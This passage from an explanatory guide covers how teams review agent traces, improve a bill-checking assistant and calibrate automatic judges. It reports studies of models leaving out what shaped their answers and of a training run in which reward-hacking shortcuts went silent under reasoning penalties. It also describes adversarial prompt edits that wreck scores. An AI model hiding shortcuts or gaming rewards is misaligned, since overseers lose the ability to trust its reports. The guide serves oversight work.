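A model can draft the questions and the answers. It reads ten runs chosen at random and a one-line goal from the reviewer, then proposes up to three questions with up to four possible answers each. For the goal of finding which step caused a wrong answer, one model proposed asking whether each step was correct, with the choices yes, no and irrelevant, and added the rule that a reviewer should choose no only for a clear mistake. The model then answers the same questions the reviewer sees. Annotrace records whether each answer came from a person or a model, and a model's suggestion never replaces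 a person's decision.

The tool puts the model's questions ahead of much of the reviewer's reading, which Husain and Shankar advise against. Huang and colleagues reply in effect that it displays the traces first and leaves its proposals in editable boxes. But in their demonstration, a visitor loads a run, accepts the proposed labels and overrules the model on one step in under two minutes, which is too little time to form an independent view. Reviewers may also be inclined to accept an answer that is already filled in.

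There is little evidence on Annotrace so far. On 40 runs, it divided the traces into the same 235 units that an earlier team had marked by hand, so it can reuse that team's labels. Two models then labelled the same six runs and agreed on 20 of 22 answers (91%). With so few answers, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%, and agreement between two models doesn't establish that either would agree with a person. The study didn't measure reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people work faster or find more errors with Annotrace than with a spreadsheet. Annotrace is worth trying on a few dozen traces for a team that needs step labels on runs by several cooperating agents. A home-made page would probably suit the bill assistant better, because it is a single agent with 12 steps.

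### Whether a better display helps people find errors

Several groups have tested whether people judge a model's reasoning better when a program lays it out for them. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, with 125 students at two American universities, in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems, each four to seven steps long, and decided whether each solution was right and, if not, which step was wrong. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats: ordinary text, text shown one step at a time with colours for the quantities, a layout resembling a short computer program, or a graph whose boxes and arrows showed how each number fed into the next. The last three formats were interactive and also put the problem and a summary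 of its facts beside the solution.

| Format | Right verdicts | Wrong step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive format beat plain text on both measures of accuracy by more than chance would explain. The three formats did not differ reliably in correct verdicts, so the features they shared, such as the summary and the colours, may matter more than the graph. The differences in time were too small to be reliable. Even if the graph does reduce time by about 10%, that is less than 40 seconds out of 6 minutes.

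The verdict scores are less impressive than they look because nine of the ten solutions contained an error. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any of the four groups. The scores for finding the wrong step are better evidence, because guessing would rarely succeed. Zhou and colleagues print the same test result for verdicts, steps found and time, which can hardly be right for all three. But their separate comparisons between pairs of formats do differ, so the finding about steps probably stands.

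In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) found no gain in accuracy from a layout meant to make a model's reasoning easier to check. Eighty people each checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, so accepting every solution would score only 50%. The errors were the model's own. One group saw ordinary written reasoning, and the other saw self-contained steps with links that highlighted the earlier steps they relied on. People rated the second layout easier to use and more useful, but they gave the right verdict 62% of the time, compared with 68% for plain text, a difference that could be due to chance. The layout also made the solutions about three times as long, which may have cancelled out its benefits. A team that chose its review tool by reviewers' preferences could therefore end up with one that doesn't help them catch more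 errors.

The reasoning in these two experiments was short, but DeepSeek-R1 and similar models often write pages of it, going back over their work several times. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second model to divide such reasoning into four phases (defining the problem, a first solution, checking and a final answer) and summarise each. Readers could view the phases as a set of blocks or along a timeline, and open any phase to see the original text. Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, on three different problems.

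With the displays, people wrote better summaries of the model's approach (a median score of 1.5 out of 2, against 1 with raw text) and reported less effort, though they took about as long. They judged the model's answer correctly in 17 of 18 cases with raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline, but the problems were easy enough to solve without help, so this test could reveal little about the displays' effect. The largest improvement was in estimating how much of the reasoning went on checking, where the typical error fell from 14.6 percentage points to 0.3, but the displays showed that figure on the screen. On a harder question, finding the step at which the model became confident, 13 people were right with the blocks, 11 with raw text and 8 with the timeline.

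ReasonDiag, a tool presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), also looks for errors in a model's reasoning. It splits the reasoning into sentences and works out which earlier sentences each one depends on. It then checks facts by searching the web, and checks logic with a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from its premises. The display marks suspect sentences in red and draws lines from them to the later steps they affect. On 1,171 sentences labelled by people, ReasonDiag caught 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its warnings were right. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its warnings were right. Chen and colleagues accept the false alarms because a missed error sends the reader back to search the whole text. But with about seven in ten warnings false, reviewers may soon stop taking them seriously.

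Sixteen people tried ReasonDiag on two reasoning traces. In one, a mathematics student followed the tool's red lines back from a wrong answer through 97 steps of arithmetic and found that the model had failed to reduce a digit after borrowing from it. In the other, about baseball statistics, a machine learning student noticed that the model expressed uncertainty about some figures it recalled but later treated them as established. Participants rated the tool around 6 out of 7 on most questions. Nobody reviewed the traces as plain text for comparison, so the ratings can't show that the tool helped people find more errors or work faster. Several participants complained that the lines became impossible to follow when one step affected many others.

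That complaint bears on whether graphs would also help with long agent traces. A graph of several hundred steps, unlike one of seven, does not fit on a screen. Agent runs also contain tool results, parallel branches and retries, and Felder and colleagues suggest that they may need displays that combine trees with graphs. None of these experiments tested the further difficulty of finding a missing step. In school mathematics, the error is usually visible in some step, but the bill assistant's worst mistake is failing to look up the night rate. A display of every step it took would not show the missing lookup. A page that puts the full tariff next to the answer is more likely to expose the mistake.

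On present evidence, a clearer layout probably helps people find the faulty step in short reasoning and makes longer reasoning easier to follow. No experiment here shows that it saves much time or improves verdicts on long agent runs. The bill company can test this with its calibration set, whose right answers it already knows. Two reviewers who haven't seen those answers could each check 20 bills in the logging platform and a different 20 on the new page, with the second reviewer swapping the two sets. The 80 reviews would cost $480, and the team could compare both minutes spent and errors missed. About half the bills should be wrong, so that a reviewer who fails every bill doesn't score well.

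### What no display can show

These tools all show what the model wrote, which may leave out what determined its answer. Pham and colleagues separate two questions that reviewers easily confuse. The first is whether the documents given to the model support a step, which a person can check by reading them. The second, which researchers call *process faithfulness*, is whether the step reflects how the model reached its answer. A step can pass one test and fail the other. For example, the bill assistant might correctly write that the night rate is 22 cents but still take its total from the figure printed on the bill. The *GRACE* labels cover only the first question, and reviewers can't answer the second by reading, however carefully they do it.

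Researchers measure the gap by changing something in the input and observing how the answer changes. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published by Anthropic in 2025, used planted hints like those described earlier. When a model had used the hint to choose its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Both models are now old, and hints in exam questions are an artificial test, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would leave out what influenced its answer about an electricity bill. They do show that a model can omit such an influence more often than it mentions it. The 2026 probe experiments described earlier reached a similar conclusion by examining the models' internal activity. Training that penalises what a model writes in its reasoning could widen the gap.

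A good display may make this problem worse. Felder and colleagues say they make no claim about whether the reasoning matches the model's actual computation. Yet one of their participants said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". The participant had understood only an account of how the model got the result, and dividing any account into tidy phases with summaries makes it more persuasive, whether or not it is true.

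The bill company can protect itself by having reviewers judge the tool calls and the final answer before they see the written reasoning. Label Studio's agent template has a setting that hides the reasoning steps, which HumanSignal suggests for reviewing only visible behaviour. If the assistant never queried the tariff database, the answer should fail however good the explanation is.

The team can also use the researchers' method. It takes a bill with a correct total of $92.80, changes the printed total to $120 and runs the assistant several times on each version. If the answer moves towards $120, the assistant is copying the printed figure, even if its written steps show a calculation. The test takes a few model calls and no reviewer time. It only detects influences that somebody has thought of, so the team still needs people who know how electricity bills go wrong.

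## Turning reviewers' findings into a better model

The bill company now has a table of failures and a set of labelled traces. In rough order of increasing cost, it can edit the prompt or a tool, keep the failures as tests, have a program rewrite the prompt, train the model on corrected answers, or build a reward model. The later options generally need more labels and leave less that an approver can read.

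### Correcting the prompt or a tool

The developer first works out what causes the error. The 500 answers a month that use an out-of-date tariff may come from a database query that returns all the supplier's price lists, past and present. If the developer limits the query to the list in force on the bill's date, the assistant can't choose the wrong one. A short program can also add the standing charge exactly once. These tool fixes work on every bill, whereas a model may not follow an instruction every time.

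For the night-rate mistake, the developer tries the prompt first and adds the line "Look up the time bands, and charge night units at the night rate." The model now gets all eight failed bills right. The team expected this, so it also tests two other groups. It collects 50 new bills with a night rate, which a program can find because they list two meter readings, and pays a reviewer $300 to work out the right totals. It also takes 50 bills without a night rate that the old version got right in the first sample.

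On the night-rate bills, errors fall from 16 to 4. On the ordinary bills, they rise from 0 to 2 because the assistant invents a night rate. Over a month, that would mean about 600 fewer night-rate errors and 250 new errors on ordinary bills. But the second estimate rests on only two cases. The true number of new errors could be anywhere from about 30 to 860, so the edit might do more harm than good. The developer changes the wording to "If the tariff lists a night rate, charge night units at that rate", and the two failed ordinary bills now pass, though the team needs fresh bills to confirm the gain.

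### Keeping failures as tests

A team can turn each confirmed failure into a permanent test. It saves the bill and that day's tariff, records the right answer and chooses how to check the model's answer. Then it runs the test on the old version, which should fail, since otherwise the test doesn't detect the fault. If the fix makes the test pass, the team keeps the test and reruns it after every later change, including a change of model.

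Code checks can reuse the result of a reviewer's six minutes of work. Once someone has established that the household owes $92.80, code can compare every future answer on that bill with the figure. The tariff question is open-ended in general, but its answer can be checked for this bill. Code can also check whether an answer includes the refund deadline. A reviewer or an automatic judge still has to assess the explanation.

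The same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next, so each test needs several runs. An assistant that gets a bill right 70% of the time will pass three runs in a row only 34% of the time.

These tests show whether old failures have returned, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate, because the team chose cases that had already gone wrong. A version that passes every test may still get many of next month's bills wrong in new ways.

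### Having a program rewrite the prompt

Instead of writing the new line, a developer can give the labelled bills to an *optimiser*, a program that proposes changes and keeps those that raise a score. In one such optimiser, GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), a model reads traces and written feedback and then rewrites the prompt (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). With the 100 bills from the first sample, GEPA would work as follows.

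1. GEPA splits the bills into a feedback group of, say, 40 and a selection group of 60. It scores the starting prompt on the selection group.
2. It runs a prompt on a few bills from the feedback group, say three, and collects the trace, the score and any written feedback for each.
3. A model reads all this alongside the current prompt, works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new prompt.
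4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three bills. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the prompt. Otherwise it scores the prompt on the 60 selection bills and adds it to a pool.
5. It draws a prompt from the pool and goes back to step 2. When it has used up its budget of runs, it returns the prompt with the best average on the selection bills.

For the draw in step 5, GEPA notes which prompts have the top score on each selection bill. It drops any prompt that another one matches or beats on every bill, and favours those that lead on the most bills. A prompt that handles night rates well and refund deadlines badly can therefore survive, and later versions can build on it. On four tasks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always improving the current best prompt.

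Suppose one of the three bills has a night rate and the assistant charges $98.80. The reviewer's note reads: "Night rate applies from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. 100 of the 310 units fall in it, so the total is $92.80." The note and the trace may be enough for the rewriting model to detect that the assistant fetched only the first row of the tariff, a problem the developer's own edit did not address. A note that describes the bill is more useful here than one that describes the mistake, because every new prompt produces answers that no reviewer has seen. A code check can score those answers against the stored total, so the search needs no further reviewer time. But the prompt that scores best on totals may still produce poor explanations, and if the team adds a judge to score the explanations, the judge's errors will affect which prompts the search selects.

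Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on six benchmarks, using Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The average score was 45.2% with the starting prompts, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA. Reinforcement learning scored higher than GEPA only on competition mathematics, by 38% to 32%. They report that GEPA used up to 35 times fewer runs, but that figure excludes runs made after GEPA found its best prompt, which nobody can recognise at the time. Over the whole search, GEPA averaged about 3,900 runs per task, most of them to score prompts on the selection group, against 24,000 for reinforcement learning. The prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9 points, while prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised it by about 12.

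A prompt that scores well on the selection group can still do worse than the original on new examples. One version of GEPA, which also merges successful prompts, ended at 28.2% on the test questions of an instruction-following benchmark where the original prompt scored 36.9%. Since the original prompt was in the pool, the chosen one must have done at least as well on the selection questions. Agrawal and colleagues also reversed the search to look for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. Inserting trivia, such as the fact that honey never spoils, cut GPT-5 Mini's score on a mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. A team is unlikely to make such a harmful edit by chance, but the result shows how much an irrelevant sentence can matter. The bill company should therefore test GEPA's prompt on bills that the program never saw, as it did with the hand-written line.

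The evidence for GEPA comes mostly from tasks with automatic scoring. Agrawal and colleagues suggest giving it explanations written by people, but their main comparisons don't measure how much such explanations would help. When Ye and Benton tried this kind of prompt rewriting on open-ended tasks, they got no improvement on short stories by Qwen3 8B and about a quarter of the possible gain on research plans by Claude Haiku 4.5.

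### Training on corrected answers

*Fine-tuning* means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose. The reviewer supplies a corrected answer as well as a verdict, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the corrected one. Fine-tuning requires access to the model's weights or a vendor that offers it as a service.

Wu, Swearngin and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested what kind of correction works best in *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*. They asked 21 professional designers to give feedback on web pages that a model had written. In some tasks, the designers used the standard method of picking the better of two pages. In others, they wrote comments, sketched on a picture of the page or revised the page directly in design software. The researchers collected about 1,500 annotations, converted them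 into pairs of an original and an improved version, and trained models to make the improved version more likely.

Sketches and direct revisions improved the models significantly more than rankings did, according to people who compared the resulting pages. The best model, which is open-source, beat GPT-5, a leading proprietary model at the time. The pairs made from designers' own edits also led to less disagreement than the rankings did.

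A likely reason is that two independently written pages differ in dozens of ways, and a ranking doesn't indicate which differences mattered. A page and its corrected version differ mainly in what the designer changed. Wu and colleagues add that ranking often forces designers to choose between two flawed pages without letting them suggest a fix.

For the bill company, the correction should start where the run went wrong. If the reviewer changes $98.80 to $92.80 but not the tool calls, the training example shows an assistant reaching the right total without looking up the night rate. The reviewer, or a developer, should add the missing lookup and then regenerate the rest of the answer. If each review then takes 10 minutes, 1,500 corrections would take 250 hours, which is hard to justify for a mistake that one line in the prompt may fix. Corrections make more sense for faults that are hard to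 put into instructions, such as accurate explanations that customers don't understand.

### Labels on every step

To train on far more outputs than people can correct, a team needs a reward model and has to decide what it will score. An *outcome reward model* gives one score to the whole answer, while a *process reward model* scores each step of the written reasoning. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a process model learns from step labels in the same way as an outcome model learns from answer labels.

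In 2022, Uesato and others found that labelling each step and labelling only the final answer led to similar results on primary school arithmetic, though step labels needed less data. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder mathematics problems, a stronger model and many more labels.

"Let's Verify Step by Step" had GPT-4 write solutions one step to a line. People then marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covered steps that were valid but made no progress or might mislead. For most of the project, labelling of a solution stopped at the first negative step. The labellers could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because seeing one might have biased them towards its method. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and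 the researchers kept adding similar questions during the work to catch people whose labelling got worse. The published dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

The reward model trained on these labels estimates the chance that each step is correct, and the score for a solution is the product of those chances. If a bill trace has 12 steps and each scores 0.98, the trace scores 0.78. If one of them drops to 0.1, the trace scores 0.08. One serious mistake is enough to give a solution a low score, although long solutions also lose a little for their length.

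Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose among many solutions to each problem. Choosing with the process reward model gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than choosing with the outcome model or taking the most common answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9% for the process model, 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the most common answer.

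The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so comparing them was not a clean test. The researchers therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, labelled by the large process reward model instead of people. The models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. The researchers attribute this to the extra information in a step label. Marking a long solution "wrong" does not show where the error is, and on hard problems most solutions are wrong, so the label adds little.

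The researchers also got more from each label by favoring solutions that reached a wrong answer but got a high score from the current reward model. Each of these was certain to contain an error that the reward model had missed. In the small-scale test, one label on these solutions improved the reward model as much as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen ones. The bill company could do something similar by giving reviewers the bills that its judge passed but a code check failed.

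Researchers still train process reward models in 2026 but have largely stopped paying people for the labels. One substitute is to sample continuations. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes an experiment that sampled 15 solutions for each question and then had the model finish each solution 8 times from every intermediate step. If six of the eight continuations reach the right answer, the step looks sound. For six-step solutions, this takes about 700 continuations per question, with no human labour. The method needs a checkable final answer, though, and it measures whether the model can still succeed from a given step, so a wrong step that the model usually corrects later will get a good label.

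Other researchers copy the step judgements of a stronger model, or label the steps with formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a step checker from verdicts on whole solutions alone. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that an agent's steps are harder to judge. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but whether an agent should have opened a particular document often becomes clear only from the outcome of the run.

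Developers also treat the scores with more caution. Lightman and colleagues used their reward model only to pick solutions, not to train GPT-4. Training is a harder test because of over-optimisation, in which a model learns to raise its score without reasoning better. *VeriGate* (2026) advises against relying on a process reward model as the main training signal. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without one, using checks on final answers instead. At present, step-level reward models are best seen as a supplement to such checks in mathematics, and as a less certain option for agents.

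### Correcting the proxy score as training goes on

If a model will eventually exploit its reward model, developers can pause training before this does harm, have experts judge the new outputs, and correct the reward model before continuing. Ye and Benton tested how many expert judgements this takes on two open-ended tasks.

In the first task, Qwen3 8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words on a given topic. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and planned the best first experiment, with enough detail for a researcher to finish it in about a week. Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans, writing a long critique of each output and giving it a score out of 100. The proxy score came from a weak model based on the one being trained.

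To see how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which took around 100,000 judgements. The stories gained 39 points and the plans 18. They then measured every cheaper method by the share of that gain it achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

Training on the weak model's scores without correction recovered 8% of the gap on stories and 39% on plans, even when the researchers measured each run at its best point.

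The first way of correcting the proxy changed its grading instructions but not its weights. A strong model compared the expert's critiques with the weak model's and wrote a rubric. The researchers generated 10 or 20 rubrics, kept the three whose scores best matched the expert's on several hundred outputs, and averaged their scores. After every 50 training steps, they asked the expert to score 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores had clearly fallen, they went back and wrote new rubrics from fresh critiques. Most of the expert's time went into choosing rubrics and checking for over-optimisation, and little into writing critiques.

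The second way was to fine-tune the proxy on the expert's full critiques, starting with a large batch and adding a smaller one every few hundred steps.

| Correction to the proxy | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert judgements saved | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert judgements saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New grading instructions | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | up to 35% | 30 times fewer |
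| Fine-tuning, smaller batches | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, larger batches | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | not stated |

Giving the proxy new instructions clearly improved it for stories, though nearly all the gain came in the first round. For plans, new instructions were no better than leaving the proxy as it was. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks, but a small amount at the start made the proxy agree less with the expert, so the first batch had to contain thousands of critiques.

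The written critiques were more useful than the scores. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as in the best run on stories, training over-optimised within 200 steps after every correction. A proxy that learned from the critiques alone did as well as one that had both. One explanation is that a score of 62 is consistent with many theories of what the expert likes, and training will find outputs that score highly under the wrong theories. A critique rules out many of those theories. Human experts may also find it easier to explain what is wrong with a story than to score it out of 100.

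Fresh critiques also mattered. When the researchers restarted training from the original Qwen3 8B, proxies from the second and third rounds closed the whole gap, but the first-round proxy, trained only on the untrained model's stories, did not.

Ye and Benton tried two ways of selecting outputs for critique, and neither produced a better proxy than choosing at random. One picked the outputs on which the proxy's own scores varied most, and the other picked those on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert. Lightman and colleagues did find that selection helped, but under very different conditions. They chose from up to 1,000 solutions per problem to train a model's weights, and could tell by code which solutions were wrong, whereas Ye and Benton chose five or ten critiques from about 100 to put into a prompt. Ye and Benton's result is a reason not to build an elaborate selection system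 for a rubric, but it is weak evidence about selection at a larger scale.

The main limit of the study is that its expert was a stronger model. Claude Opus can write thousands of long critiques, and its scores typically varied by only 4 or 5 points when it graded the same story repeatedly. Human experts would probably be less consistent and might disagree about what makes a good story. Claude Opus also did the final marking, so the study shows that the stories better matched its judgments, not that people would enjoy them more. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. Even the cheapest fine-tuning run on stories began with 3,000 critiques, which would take a person 750 hours at 15 minutes each.

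### Training on the written reasoning

Reviewers often learn most from a model's written reasoning, so developers may want to train on what they find there. In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well as its answers (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). A shortcut is a way of earning a high score without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the test cases.

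Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

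At the start, about 11 of every 100 shortcuts were silent. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as those features, there were 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. By this rough estimate, silent shortcuts quadrupled, while a developer who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement. In a similar run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

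This was one small run, and the effect may differ between models. In the LessWrong thread *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) points out that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. A model with more control could presumably leave out more.

Google's finding also weakens an argument for step labels. Lightman and colleagues expected that rewarding steps people approve of would make reasoning easier to interpret and models safer. Their experiment couldn't test this, because they never used the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Rewarding correct algebra may do less harm than punishing admissions of cheating, but both put pressure on what the model writes. A reviewer who marks down a step for revealing a bad motive encourages the model to write steps that look better, even if the motive remains.

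The bill company can still act on what its reviewers read. Suppose the assistant writes, "The printed total is probably right, so I will use it." If the team trains the model to avoid sentences like that one, the model may keep copying the total without saying so. The team should keep the bill with the altered printed total as a permanent test and leave the written reasoning out of the score. Similarly, an optimiser such as GEPA can have its rewriting model read the reasoning to diagnose a failure, but it should choose which prompts to keep by scoring the tool calls and the answer.

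## Checking an automatic judge against human labels

A prompt optimiser or a training run needs far more verdicts than the bill company's reviewers can give, and so does a team that wants to know each month how many of its 10,000 answers were wrong. An automatic judge can mark every answer, but the team first has to measure the judge's errors on a calibration set of answers that both the judge and the reviewers have marked.

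### Building and testing a judge

*AI Evals* advises teams to build a judge only for a failure that persists after they have fixed the prompt and that code can't detect. A judge needs 100 or more labels and weekly upkeep, whereas a code check takes little work to write and maintain. For the bill assistant, the missing refund deadline is a good candidate for a judge. Code can look for a deadline that a reviewer has recorded for a stored bill, but a new bill requires reading the supplier's terms to work out whether a deadline applies.

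The judge should look only for that failure. According to *AI Evals*, the most common mistake is asking one judge to catch many kinds of error at once. A narrow judge is easier to bring into line with reviewers' labels, and when it fails an answer, the team knows what to fix. The judge should return a pass or a fail rather than a score out of 5, because people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4 and choose the middle when unsure. It should see only the parts of the trace it needs, which here are the bill, the supplier's terms and the final answer.

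One drawback of narrow judges is that their false alarms add up. Suppose an answer has to pass five judges, and each wrongly fails 2% of right answers. If their mistakes are unrelated, the five together fail nearly 10% of right answers, which gives about the same 90% sensitivity as the single judge in the earlier calibration example.

Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels from a trusted expert for each type of failure, split three ways. The developer may use 10% to 20% as examples in the judge's instructions. Another 40% to 45% form a development set, on which the developer compares the judge's verdicts with the labels, reads the disagreements and rewrites the instructions. The remaining 40% to 45% are kept for one final test. The development and test sets should each contain 30 to 50 passes and 30 to 50 fails. Together they need at least 120 labels, not counting those used in the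 instructions, so 100 is too few and 200 is a safer target.

Finding enough failures can cost more than that. Only 4% of answers omit the deadline, so a reviewer reading at random would need about 2,500 reviews, at a cost of $15,000, to collect 100 of them. If all of these failures occur in bills that involve a refund, and one bill in five does, reading only those bills cuts the work to 500 reviews and $3,000. The team could also delete the sentence about the deadline from good answers, which costs almost nothing, but these artificial failures may be easier for a judge to detect than real ones.

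The final test set has to stay untouched until the developer has finished the judge. *AlignEval* (Yan, 2024) describes a free tool that tunes a judge automatically, and reports that development and test scores sometimes diverge sharply when each set has only 25 examples. If the developer changes the judge after a disappointing final test, that test set has become part of development, and the team needs new labelled examples. Even an untouched test set gives only a rough estimate. For example, a judge that marks 32 of 45 wrong answers as wrong has a measured specificity of 71%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 82%.

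*AI Evals* lists missing context, vague instructions and bad labels among the usual causes of disagreement between the judge and the labels, and warns that automatic prompt tuning can hide these problems. If the tariff expert also struggles to decide whether an answer should pass, the team needs a clearer rule.

### Why raw agreement flatters a judge

The earlier calibration set held 200 answers, of which reviewers labelled 160 right and 40 wrong.

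| Reviewer's label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 144 | 16 | 160 |
| Wrong | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The judge and the reviewers agree on 172 answers, or 86%. That sounds good until one considers a program that passes every answer without reading it, which would agree with the reviewers 80% of the time. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* calls this the "luck floor" and recommends Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

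kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the judge and the reviewers would agree if they kept their pass rates but gave verdicts at random. Reviewers pass 80% of answers and the judge passes 78%, so both would pass 0.80 × 0.78 = 62.4% of answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.22 = 4.4%, which makes chance agreement 66.8%. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.668) / (1 − 0.668) = 0.58, compared with 0 for the program that passes everything.

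Chrome for Developers tells teams to reach a kappa of at least 0.61 between their own experts before building a judge, and to rewrite the rubric if they fall short. The bill company's judge scores just below that.

Kappa also depends on how common failures are. In the next table, the judge's sensitivity stays at 90% and its specificity at 70%, and only the share of right answers changes.

| Share of answers that are right | Agreement, this judge | Agreement, a program that passes everything | Kappa, this judge |
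|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80% | 86% | 80% | 0.58 |
| 96% | 89% | 96% | 0.30 |

As the assistant improves, the judge's raw agreement rises and its kappa halves, though the judge has not changed. At 96%, the program that reads nothing has higher agreement than the judge. So a team shouldn't compare kappas from tasks with very different failure rates, and it should also always record sensitivity and specificity. Their sum minus 1, known as *Youden's J*, is 0.6 in every row.

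### Correcting the judge's pass rate

A judge with known error rates can still give a good estimate of how many answers are right, because its errors are predictable on average. Lee and colleagues adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The judge passes two kinds of answer: right ones that it recognises and wrong ones that it misses. So

judge's pass rate = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity).

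Collecting the terms that contain the true accuracy gives

judge's pass rate = true accuracy × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity),

and solving for the true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The bill company's judge passes 78% of the month's answers, so the true accuracy is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.6 = 80%.

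This judge's two kinds of error cancel out only when 75% of the answers are right. If fewer are right, its pass rate is too high. For example, it would pass 60% of answers if 50% were right. If more are right, its pass rate is too low, and it would pass 84% if 90% were right.

This also distorts measured progress. Suppose the team raises the assistant's accuracy from 80% to 90%. The judge's pass rate rises only from 78% to 84%, so a gain of 10 points looks like 6. The second form of the equation shows that the judge multiplies every change in accuracy by J, which is 0.6 here. If J is 0, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and no formula can recover the assistant's accuracy from its verdicts.

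### What the labels buy

The correction relies on estimates of sensitivity and specificity, and these are uncertain because they come from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected accuracy. Write θ for the corrected accuracy, p for the judge's pass rate on n answers, q₁ for sensitivity measured on m₁ right answers, and q₀ for specificity measured on m₀ wrong answers. Then

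variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

The first term comes from the judged answers and the other two from the labels. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of the estimate.

Suppose reviewers label 500 random answers for $3,000 and find 400 right and 100 wrong, and the judge marks all 10,000 answers. The three terms are 0.000017, 0.000084 and 0.000144. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives a variance of 0.00068, so the interval is 80% plus or minus 5.1 points. Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the labels, so judging a million answers would hardly narrow the interval.

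If the company ignores the judge and simply counts its 500 labels, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 / 500 and the interval is plus or minus 3.5 points, which is narrower than the interval from the corrected judge. About 235 labels used alone would match the corrected judge, because the correction uses the labels to measure the judge's errors and ignores that 400 of the 500 answers were right.

A better judge reverses the result. With a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, the corrected interval is plus or minus 2.3 points, which would take about 1,150 labels without the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the corrected estimate beats the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and the judge marks an unlimited number of answers, their condition implies that both must be about 85% when half the answers are right, 89% when 80% are right, and 96% when 95% are right.

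Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two anonymous replies. None was good enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough, so whether a judge helps depends on the task as well as the judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

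The team can get more from the same labels by using them for both purposes. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the judge's pass rate on all the answers, then adds the average gap between the reviewers and the judge on the labelled ones:

estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (reviewers' pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the labelled answers).

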